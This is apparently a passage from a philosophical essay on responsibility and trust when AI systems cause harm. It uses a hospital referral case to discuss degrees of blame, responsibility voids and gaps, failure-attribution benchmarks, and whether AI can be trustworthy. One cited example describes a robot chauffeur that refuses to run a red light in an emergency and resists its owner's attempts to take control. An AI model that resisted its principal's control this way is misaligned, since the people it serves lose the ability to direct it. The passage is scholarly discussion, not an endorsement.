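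Now suppose that four unrelated faults occur on the same day, each enough on its own to delay the patient. The updated model misjudges the symptoms, the integrator's software drops the word "urgent" from letters, the clinician files the letter under the wrong specialty, and the scheduling agent puts every patient in a routine slot. Correcting the model would prevent the delay only if the other three faults were absent, so the developer's degree of responsibility is 1/4. The same reasoning gives 1/4 for each of the other three parties.

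| Case | Other changes that make one act decisive | Degree of each party | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Harm requires all n safeguards to fail | 0 | 1 | n |
| Any one of n faults suffices, and all occur | n − 1 | 1/n | 1 |

The same four parties appear in both versions. Adding a fifth failed safeguard would leave each party's degree of responsibility at 1, while adding a fifth fault that could have caused the error by itself would lower each party's degree to 1/5. Whether more parties dilute responsibility therefore depends on the structure of the ecosystem, particularly on whether one cause could have substituted for another. A company cannot reduce its degree of responsibility merely by pointing out how many others also failed to stop the error.

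The measure also applies to good outcomes. When all four safeguards work, each has only degree 1/4 for the patient's safety, because the other three would have to fail before it mattered. Chockler and Halpern suggest using low degrees like this as a sign that a system can tolerate faults. But low degrees also make it easy to neglect a check. A clinician who skips the letters on an ordinary day can truthfully say that it made no difference, and so can anyone else who skips a check. If all four skip their checks on the same day, though, any one of those checks would have prevented the harm.

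Another example bears on the excuse that any colleague on the shift would have approved the batch. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw has a degree of responsibility of 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst considers a situation in which Billy throws but misses. Because the degree is above zero either way, the same reasoning implies that the clinician remains a cause of the delay, as Thompson argued, though perhaps with half the degree.

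### Blame and knowledge

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an actor could have expected before acting. To calculate it, the analyst lists the situations the actor considered possible, works out the act's degree of responsibility in each, and averages the results, weighting each by how probable the actor thought that situation was.

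In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. One has a live bullet and nine have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live one. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the clinician in the referral case thinks there is a 2% chance that a batch contains a misjudged urgent letter which nobody else will catch. Approving the batch unread has a degree of responsibility of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, so the degree of blame is 0.02. If the integrator had passed on news of the update, the clinician might have put the chance at 30%, and the degree of blame would be 0.3. Which figure is fair depends on whether the clinician should have known about the update, and the formula cannot determine that. Chockler and Halpern give the similar example of a doctor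 who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. The doctor's blame is zero given what the doctor knew, but high given what the doctor should have known.

### Limits of the measure

Neither number is a moral judgment. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the actor, so a curious child who pokes a gun's trigger and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1. They say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. It can also ignore the size of a contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, and another dumps 100, both have the same degree of responsibility for the collapse.

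The degrees also need not add up to one, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages, and the law has its own rules for doing that. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead allocates responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each party's share is the difference it makes when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. These shares add up to the whole. But a simple Shapley calculation gives every party 1/4 in both versions of the referral case, because the four parties are interchangeable in each. The result no longer shows whether one party could have saved the patient by doing its job.

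Both methods need a causal model, meaning a full description of which events depend on which others, and small modelling choices can change the answer. If the model includes only that Suzy and Billy both threw, each has degree 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Similarly, in the second version of the referral case, if the request was already marked "routine" when it reached the scheduling agent, a more detailed model could show that the agent's fault never changed the booking, and the scheduling company's degree would fall from 1/4 to 0.

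Choosing between such models requires records that outsiders rarely have. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI had the data needed to work out whether its newer monitoring system would have raised an alarm before the breach.

### Responsibility voids

People can be decisive causes of an outcome without being morally responsible for it. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible. On their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only under three conditions:

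- **Agency:** the person can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- **Causal relevance:** the person's conduct was a cause of the outcome, by the same test that Porter and colleagues use.
- **Avoidance:** the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

Two friends agree to meet but forget to settle where. Grand Central Station and Café Central are equally likely, and each friend goes to a different one. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each choice has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the missed meeting, because either friend could have prevented it by going to the other place. But neither could have known this, and neither had a better option, since both places were equally likely. Braham and van Hees therefore conclude that neither friend is morally responsible.

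Companies can fail to coordinate in the same way. The integrator might use 1 for the most urgent patients while the scheduling company uses 1 for the least urgent. This would be a void only if neither company could have asked the other. Usually either could have asked, which would have made a mismatch less likely, so both had a better option and there is no void.

Committees can also appear to create voids. Suppose three managers decide whether the hospital should buy the referral assistant by voting separately on its accuracy, security and price. Each manager thinks it fails on a different point, so all three oppose the purchase. Yet the assistant passes on every point by two votes to one, and the hospital buys it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that nobody is responsible for a decision like this. Braham and van Hees reply that any of the managers could have voted against the assistant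 on all three points, so there is a void only if it is wrong to vote tactically.

They also recognise voids that arise when everyone involved has a false but justified belief that the harm cannot happen. They consider such cases rare in committees but are less confident about other settings. In the referral case, the hospital might claim to have held such a belief on the morning after the update, but the developer could not, because it knew the model had changed.

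Braham and van Hees prove that rules can prevent voids altogether, but when there are at least three possible outcomes, such rules must either give one person the power to dictate the outcome or sometimes make people responsible for different features of it. They call the latter fragmentation and prefer it to the alternatives. Fragmentation often seems right in an AI ecosystem, since the developer could answer for the misjudged symptoms and the hospital for the size of the batch, but people can then dispute whose part mattered more. The theorem also shows only that a void or fragmentation is possible under any non-dictatorial procedure, and does not show how often either will occur.

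### Overlapping responsibility

When several parties are responsible for the same outcome, each can point to the others. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) investigates whether a decision process can avoid this. It counts a party as responsible if, at some point, that party could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. When the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

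They prove that when parties decide in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did, a process can rule out such overlaps only if a single party always ends up with full power over the decision. With two parties, one of them must have this power from the start. With more than two, the earlier choices can determine who gets it. The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote by paper ballot, because the voters don't act in turn.

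The demand for a guarantee can produce odd results. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) give an example in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. Three factories take turns to dump waste, and fish die if two of them use the same lake. The first factory uses lake A, the second can use B or C, and the third can use A or C. If the second chooses C, fish will die whatever the third does, yet nobody counts as responsible. The second factory could have chosen B, but the third might then have chosen A, so the second never had a strategy that was certain to save the fish. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge that one might still blame the second factory, and they discuss a broader definition of responsibility for such cases.

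In the referral case, the stricter definition would probably clear the developer, because organisations downstream could always have added their own errors. It would make the clinician responsible, as the last person able to stop the booking. An investigator who treats a formal definition as a complete account of responsibility can therefore reproduce the moral crumple zone.

Naumov and Tao regard overlapping responsibility as generally undesirable, whereas Mohsen and Naumov treat it as a safeguard. Mohsen and Naumov propose a design standard called peer k-oversight, under which at least k agents must be responsible for every harmful outcome. If k is 2, a single rogue agent cannot cause the harm unless another agent passes up a chance to prevent it. They prove that if some division of the decisions among agents meets this standard, then some division among just k agents does too, and they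 give an efficient method for finding one. For AI ecosystems, their view seems the better starting point, because the overlap that lets two companies blame each other also gives the patient two chances of rescue, and making blame simpler is not a good enough reason to remove one of them.

### Finding the agent that failed

Applying these measures first requires reconstructing what happened. For a team of AI agents, this can mean reading a long log of their messages and actions. Researchers have tested whether AI models can do this task, which they call automated failure attribution.

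*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a multi-agent system's failure. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts needed about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

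Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step where the error occurred, but was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero with every method.

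Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several in October 2026. The table compares their best results with GPT-4o's best average results on the same two kinds of log.

| What the model had to find | GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | Best newer model (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
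| Agent, short logs | 52.7% | 66.7% (Opus 5) |
| Agent, long logs | 54.3% | 82.1% (Opus 5) |
| Step, short logs | 20.4% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Step, long logs | 7.9% | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

The comparison is not exact. The 2026 percentages correspond to about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log shifts the long-log result by more than three points, but the gains are far too large for that to explain them. Finding the step remains harder than naming the agent, partly because an agent usually acts several times, so a model can name the right agent but pick the wrong step.

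Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, an open model, and it found the right step in 47.6% of short logs. When asked directly, the same model found it at most 14.3% of the time. Because the classifier learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark, part of this gap may come from patterns specific to it. Other researchers are designing specialised tools, such as *StepFinder* (2026), which gives every step an error score and takes into account where the step falls in the log.

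This accuracy is already useful for maintenance. Even in 2025, Zhang and colleagues' methods could identify which agent in a system failed most often across many logs, although they were often wrong about individual failures. The accuracy is much less adequate for deciding a single dispute, since even the best method for long logs identifies the wrong agent almost one time in five.

The task also allows for only one culprit. If all four safeguards fail in the referral case, each party has degree 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, but the benchmark's rule would select only the earliest decisive error. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, notes that researchers could extend the task to several agents or a whole causal chain. Even then, a log of agents' messages would not include the developer's decision to release the update without testing it on referral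 letters, or the hospital's decision to put forty suggestions on a screen. An investigator would also have to assemble the log, because each of the four organisations would hold only part of it.

Finding the faulty agent also does not make anyone answer for the fault. Cranefield and Oren (2026) point out in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that researchers on multi-agent systems have concentrated on assigning blame and neglected the other stages of accountability.

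## Whether there can be harm for which nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees looked for responsibility voids, harms for which nobody is responsible, among people who act together, and expected them to be rare in committees. Andreas Matthias had already argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines regularly produce such harms, even when few people are involved.

### The argument from control

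The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over what a learning machine does.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for what the machine does.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it knows what to expect and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, so no manual can fully describe what it will do.

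One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors beforehand, because the lift learns by making them.

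Matthias thinks harm for which nobody is responsible existed before learning machines. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, and he thinks giving up the machines is unrealistic.

Matthias also says little in defence of the third premise, since his gap concerns the human side of the relationship. Robert Sparrow defended it in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose its targets badly. The commanding officer sent it out but did not determine its targets. Sparrow held that the weapon cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. He added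 a moral premise, which Matthias does not use, that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He therefore concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

### Four kinds of gap

Both arguments are mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that other kinds of responsibility can also be missing, for different reasons. The last column of the table below applies their four kinds of responsibility to the referral case.

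| Gap | What is missing | In the referral case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Every party has a good excuse for the delay |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The clinician cannot tell the patient why the assistant suggested a routine appointment |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to a public forum | A public hospital cannot tell a parliamentary committee how it ranks patients, because the integrator keeps the method secret |
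| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The integrator's engineers believe that testing after an update is somebody else's job |

A gap in active responsibility can exist before anyone is hurt, and it takes two forms. In the first, people don't recognize an obligation. For example, a technology manager may sincerely believe that reducing a product's harm to its users is not part of the job. In the second, people know their obligation but are unable to meet it. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know exactly what the law requires, but lack the training to comply or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

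Closing one gap can leave another open. A liability rule might get the patient compensation even if the clinician still cannot explain the assistant's output. Explaining the output would not settle whether anyone deserves blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines, since bureaucracies and companies could already produce one through the problem of many hands, which AI makes worse.

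### How much foresight responsibility requires

Matthias's argument is weakest in its premise about foresight, which does not distinguish foreseeing a particular error from foreseeing errors of that kind. He dismisses statistical knowledge, writing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not help to assign responsibility because it is no guarantee against errors. But people rarely need a guarantee to be responsible. A hospital that knows its assistant misjudges one urgent letter in 200 cannot tell which patient will suffer, but it can foresee that some will and arrange a second check. Thompson applies the same test to officials.

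Matthias concedes in a note that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point. Many of his critics consider it the main point. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who puts a car on the road, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, can be culpable for that decision even without being able to foresee the particular crash.

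Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, turns this point into a dilemma. An engineer builds an autonomous vehicle alone, makes no effort to identify its risks and sends it out, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted or controlled what it did, but she is clearly to blame. Believers in the gap can deny that she is to blame, which is implausible, or accept that a gap never arises where people were careless or malicious. If they accept this, they have to describe the remaining situations, in which someone handles an autonomous system with due care and escapes blame because of the system's autonomy. Königs claims that nobody has clearly specified such a situation, but not that none exists.

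A defender can reply that nobody writes a neural network's rules. Matthias attributes every error in a conventional program to its programmer, but a careful team can release a harmful network without any member having made a mistake. This difference is real, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because a conventional programmer whose error survived thorough review and testing also has a good excuse. Machine learning reduces the share of errors that careful people can catch, and so increases the number of harms for which nobody deserves blame, but it does not excuse anyone who was careless.

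Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply differently by asking what due care means. They are answering the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compared AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses although nobody was culpable, and society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. But people broadly agree on what reasonable care involves for bridges, while they dispute it for AI. If engineers alone decide what it involves, they may honestly conclude that they did all anyone could expect. For a similar reason, courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions.

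In the referral case, without an accepted standard for how many letters the integrator should have retested the assistant on, an investigator may be unable to say whether a test on five hundred was careless. This makes it uncertain whether the integrator is to blame, which is a weaker conclusion than Matthias's.

### Whether the machine could be responsible

Porter and colleagues list several reasons, besides their own, that philosophers give for denying that AI systems are moral agents, including that the systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding and the capacity to act for reasons of their own. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) questions how much these capacities matter for responsibility. He treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices that can include new kinds of participants. People can object to what a machine did, correct it and restrict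 what it may do next, even if it cannot deserve to suffer.

Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues describe this practice and suggest that a court could similarly seize the operating funds of an AI agent that has no identifiable owner.

This would give an injured person a source of compensation, but it would not provide someone who deserves punishment, as Sparrow demands, or someone who regrets what happened. It would also add nothing in the referral case, where the scheduling agent has no money of its own and its company is easy to find. Tigard's argument is most persuasive for practices that aim to correct behaviour, but the premise that the machine cannot be responsible still looks sound when responsibility means culpability.

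### Too many responsible parties

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener (2024) accepts that nobody may be to blame for some harms caused by AI, but argues that a great many people are responsible for them in another sense. He begins with the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over and kills a child. If the driver shrugged and called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time. They are entitled to ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and he owes them a reply, though it can be as short as saying that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control.

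Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it if they caused or contributed to a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. His argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when a person fails to do something they had a reason to do, even if the failure was justified, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. When a driver has failed to avoid hitting someone, an important part of the next best thing is to answer for it.

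In the referral case, the developer, the integrator, the hospital, the clinician and the scheduling company all contributed to the delay. If each had a duty to guard against such delays, each must answer to the patient. A party that contributed only a little must still answer, though its duty to do so may be weaker, or the patient may need to approach someone else first. The presence of other contributors does not reduce anyone's responsibility either. Kiener follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is divided among the people who bear it. If a party's fault would have caused the harm but something else caused it first, that party has nothing to answer for.

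The number of answerable parties depends heavily on the condition about obligations. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with that activity. This is plausible for the integrator, which built a product for ranking patients. It is less obvious for the developer of a general-purpose model, and doubtful for someone who labelled part of its training data years earlier. If these duties were narrower, far fewer parties would be answerable, though there would rarely be none.

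Other philosophers reject strict answerability altogether. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's judgement was sound. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument and offers his view as the best explanation of what the driver owes the parents.

Another objection is that the parents may get their answer and still have nobody to blame, so a gap remains. Kiener replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Once people reliably answer for the harms they contribute to, he sees no further need for blame unless their answers reveal a fault. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a wrongful death calls for blame. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about how important resentment and similar attitudes are to responsibility.

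Matthias defined a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or who is rightly subject to attitudes such as resentment. Kiener's argument is a strong reply to the claim that nobody has to explain anything, but it leaves open the possibility that nobody deserves resentment.

Luciano Floridi reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Faultless responsibility* (2016), which concerns harms that arise when many morally neutral actions combine in a network of people and machines. He proposed that every agent in the network that contributed causally to such a harm should by default bear full responsibility for it, whatever the agent intended. The idea borrows from strict liability in law. People who know the rule in advance have a reason to watch how their work combines with that of others. The integrator, for example, could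 no longer treat the developer's updates as somebody else's concern. The proposal is easier to defend as a way of improving the network than as a judgement of what each party deserves, since a careful party would start with the same responsibility as a careless one.

Kiener describes a practical dilemma that arises when many parties are responsible. Holding all of them responsible is unfeasible, but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone to volunteer. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, but volunteers don't need to if strict answerability exists. A hospital director who tells the patient "we will answer for this" is accepting a duty that the hospital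 already shares, and the patient can fairly hold the hospital to it.

### Nobody, nobody known, or several

When nobody can tell a patient who is responsible, it may be that nobody is, that someone is but cannot be identified, or that several parties are and each blames another. Discussions of the responsibility gap often don't distinguish these situations.

Several people in the referral case neglected obvious precautions, so it is not a case in which nobody is responsible. Suppose instead that the assistant makes fewer mistakes than clinicians in long trials, so the hospital lets it handle some letters alone and checks a random sample. The developer announces every update, and the integrator retests the assistant thoroughly each time. The assistant then misjudges one letter because of a turn of phrase that none of the tests contained. Everyone took reasonable care, and probably nobody deserves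 blame.

Matthias's argument needs a case like this, and such a case is possible. But a careful clinician can also misread a letter without deserving blame, so Königs could still ask what the machine's autonomy has changed. One difference is that the clinician could explain the mistake and apologise for it. On Kiener's view, the hospital still owes the patient an answer, although it can account only for its decision to use the assistant and the precautions it took.

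In another version, the integrator changed its own software on the same day as the developer's update. The developer has since retired the old model and the integrator kept no record of its change, so although one of the two companies may well have been careless, no investigator can establish which. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a gap is defective and proposes replacing it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The gap in this version is epistemic, meaning that knowledge is missing. Better records would help here, but arguments about whether anyone can control a learning machine do not. Whoever should have kept the records is also responsible for not keeping them, even if the cause of the delay is never found.

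In the original referral case, the integrator says the developer should have given notice of the update, and the developer says the integrator should have retested the assistant. The hospital says it relied on both, and the clinician says the hospital allowed no time to read the letters. All four statements may be true. Matthias's argument barely applies here, because each party could have taken a step that would have prevented the delay. Kiener's and Floridi's arguments apply directly. The patient needs one party to respond first and bring in the others, which the parties can arrange by contract before anything goes wrong.

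These cases can all look the same to the patient, who gets no answer. A company therefore has a reason to say that nobody could have foreseen any of them. Investigators should accept that claim only if their investigation supports it.

### Living with a gap

People can want to blame someone for a harm even when nobody deserves blame. John Danaher named this mismatch the retribution gap in 2016. He argued that people strongly want to see wrongdoers punished, and that robots will increasingly cause harms for which there is no suitable target. One danger is that people will find a scapegoat. Some definitions of a responsibility gap include a mismatch of this kind. *Responsibility Gaps*, for example, describes a shortfall between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that people firmly intuit there should be. Königs treats the popular demand for a culprit as an optional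 part of the definition, since nobody might be responsible for a harm whether or not anyone minds.

Königs also doubts that responsibility gaps are dangerous. A common fear is that people will take less care, and so cause more harm, when they cannot be blamed. But if gaps arise only where everyone took due care, a careless person can still be blamed. This reply works if investigators can tell who took due care. Where records are missing or the standard of care is unsettled, a careless company may escape blame. Gaps are less of a worry for compensation, because a person can owe it without deserving blame, and some legal schemes pay victims without finding anyone at fault.

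Danaher later went further and argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In some decisions, values conflict and every option sacrifices something of moral importance, so making them can be a heavy burden. Suppose two patients need the last urgent appointment and have equally strong claims to it. Letting a machine choose could spare the clinician from turning one of them away. This is humane in a way, but the benefit applies to very little of what happens in the hospital. Someone still decided how many urgent appointments to offer and what the machine should consider, and should remain responsible for those decisions.

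### What people judge in experiments

Danaher's retribution gap depends partly on how people react, which experiments can test. Kneer and Loi (2025), in *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, ran experiments with a total of 1,276 participants across five areas of AI use. To find out whether people trust AI too much or too little, they compared trust in an AI agent with trust in a human expert of equal ability. About half of the participants trusted the two equally. The pattern varied considerably between areas, so a result about trust in one use of AI may not hold for another.

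It is sensible to rely equally on a human expert and an equally able machine, because reliance should follow ability. It is less clear that trust in the fuller sense should also be equal. Someone who trusts the expert more may be expecting the expert to honour a commitment, without misjudging either one's ability.

When harm occurred, participants attributed more moral responsibility to human agents than to AI agents, but they blamed the supervisors of AI agents more than the supervisors of humans. Kneer and Loi conclude that ordinary people perceive no responsibility gap, and that retribution gaps are a real possibility. The two conclusions are compatible because people who always find someone to blame see no gap, but their desire for retribution has no proper target if the person they blame does not deserve it.

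Other experiments partly support this. Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, found that participants accepted an AI's recommendations and decisions more often than a human expert's, but considered the AI less responsible and held its programmers and sellers partly responsible instead. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and retributive dispositions*, put Sparrow's war-crime case to people in the United States, Japan and Germany, who were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible. Many people evidently do not share the philosophers' premise that a machine cannot be responsible, although they may mean something weaker by "responsible".

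Such findings are good evidence of who is likely to be blamed, and so of who needs protection from unfair blame, but they cannot establish who deserves blame. If they could, moral crumple zones would not exist, because anyone most people blamed would deserve it. Suppose the clinician in the referral case approves forty suggestions an hour, first from a junior doctor and then from the AI assistant, with the same error rate and the same time to check. Kneer and Loi's result suggests that people would blame the clinician more for missing the assistant's error, although the clinician had no more control over it. Participants may think that supervising a machine carries a heavier duty. Or they may be shifting to the clinician the blame they would otherwise have given the junior doctor, which makes sense only if responsibility is a fixed amount to be divided.

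## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy

Kneer and Loi's participants often trusted an AI agent as much as an equally able human expert. Many philosophers would call this a mistake, however good the AI was, because they think an AI system is not the kind of thing that anyone can trust. Others think people can trust it, but only in a weaker sense than they trust one another. This disagreement affects whether someone has to be responsible for an AI system. If a patient can trust only the people responsible for the referral assistant, there have to be such people, but the need for them is less clear if the patient can trust the assistant itself.

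### What trust adds to reliance

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley compares two people who depend on someone else. A thief watches a house for a month, sees that its owner leaves at nine every Monday, and plans a burglary relying on her to do so again. A man with a chronic illness is in more pain than usual and makes an appointment with the doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Both will suffer if the other person doesn't act as they expect, but only the patient trusts that person. The thief merely relies on the owner and has no right to complain if she stays at home.

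Annette Baier gave an influential explanation of this difference in 1986. For her, trusting someone means relying on their good will towards oneself, not just on their habits or fear of punishment. Trust also makes people vulnerable, since the person they trust could take advantage of them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) illustrates the point with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can rely on him, but they don't trust him. If he stopped treating them well, he would disappoint them but not betray them.

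Katherine Hawley put less weight on motives. In her 2014 account, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. One of her examples is a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others may come to rely on the sandwiches and feel disappointed when there are none, but they have no grounds for feeling betrayed, because he never undertook to feed anyone. They would have grounds if he had promised to bring lunch for a meeting and then failed to.

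*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys these debates and describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Baier identifies this factor as good will, Hawley as commitment, and the political scientist Russell Hardin as the belief that the other person takes my interests into account because they are mine. The usual test for the factor is whether it would be appropriate to feel betrayed, rather than only disappointed, when things go wrong. Because the test concerns which reaction is appropriate, it doesn't matter that people sometimes get angry at their computers.

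### Prediction or motive

*Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* (Nickel, Franssen and Kroes, 2010) divides accounts of trust into two groups. On rational-choice accounts, a person trusts when they judge that the other party will probably perform and that the risk is worth taking. The hospital in the referral case might estimate how often the assistant misjudges a letter and decide that the time it saves justifies the errors. This calculation does not require the assistant to have a mind. But Nickel, Franssen and Kroes point out that trust of this kind does not differ in principle from an engineer's judgement of reliability.

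On motivation-attributing accounts, trusting someone also means crediting them with particular motives, such as good will. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes considered the two kinds of technology that seemed most likely to qualify: intelligent systems that interact with users, and large systems made up of both people and machines. They concluded that this richer notion of trust does not straightforwardly apply to either. Any notion of trustworthy technology that did apply would have to differ significantly from trust between people.

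Calling AI trustworthy therefore poses a dilemma. The undemanding notion of trust fits AI but seems to add nothing to reliability, while the demanding notion adds something that AI seems to lack. The undemanding notion also fails to explain some ordinary reactions, such as resentment. If the hospital has merely bet on the assistant, losing the bet gives it no reason to resent anyone. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Ryan adds that competent people with the same evidence should reach similar judgements about reliability but can reasonably differ about whom to trust. For example, former enemies who sign a peace treaty may trust each other despite a long record of broken promises.

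Viehoff (2023) calls the richer model "agent-centered" because it starts from trust between people, so it is unsurprising that machines fail to qualify. A defender of trustworthy AI can ask why trust between people should be the standard for everything else, but then has to propose an alternative and explain how it differs from reliability.

### The case against trustworthy AI

Ryan criticises the ethics guidelines that an expert group published for the European Commission in 2019. The group wanted people to be able to trust the AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it and the wider system around it. Ryan divides trust into five components. The person who trusts is confident that the other party will do something, believes the other party is competent to do it, believes they have a suitable motive, is vulnerable if they don't do it, and may feel betrayed if they fail.

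AI can satisfy the first three conditions. A passenger can be confident in a competent self-driving car and vulnerable to its mistakes. But Ryan argues that the car cannot have the right motive, whether that motive is good will or a normative commitment. It has no feelings, so the passenger's dependence cannot move it to take more care. It is also not an appropriate subject of blame, so it cannot betray the passenger as a human driver could. Since mere reliance also involves confidence, competence and vulnerability, Ryan recommends saying "reliable AI" or just "AI" instead of "trustworthy AI".

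One of Ryan's examples comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital urgently, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists his attempts to take control. He feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to do anything else.

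Hatherley applies the argument to medicine. When a patient trusts a clinician to do something, the clinician acquires a moral responsibility to do it. If an AI system makes a fatal misdiagnosis, people look to blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, but blaming the system itself would be misguided. He also thinks something valuable could be lost even if the AI never made a serious mistake. Once machines diagnose better than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and some of the most important judgements in patients' treatment will then depend on something that cannot care about them. Hatherley notes that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, also objected to their central term.

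Durán and Pozzi report computer scientist Joanna Bryson's warning that companies will try to escape liability by pointing to the autonomy of their software. Calling the software "trustworthy" makes this easier, because it suggests that the software can let people down by itself. Some critics therefore want developers and deployers to be trustworthy *about* AI. If the hospital in the referral case advertises "trustworthy AI", a patient may think only about the software, whereas a promise to be trustworthy about how it uses AI lets the patient ask what the hospital has promised to do.

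The argument is strong because better performance alone would not answer it. An assistant that never misjudged a letter would still have no good will towards the patient. The argument also relies only on the premise that a machine cannot be culpable, which looked sound in the discussion of responsibility gaps.

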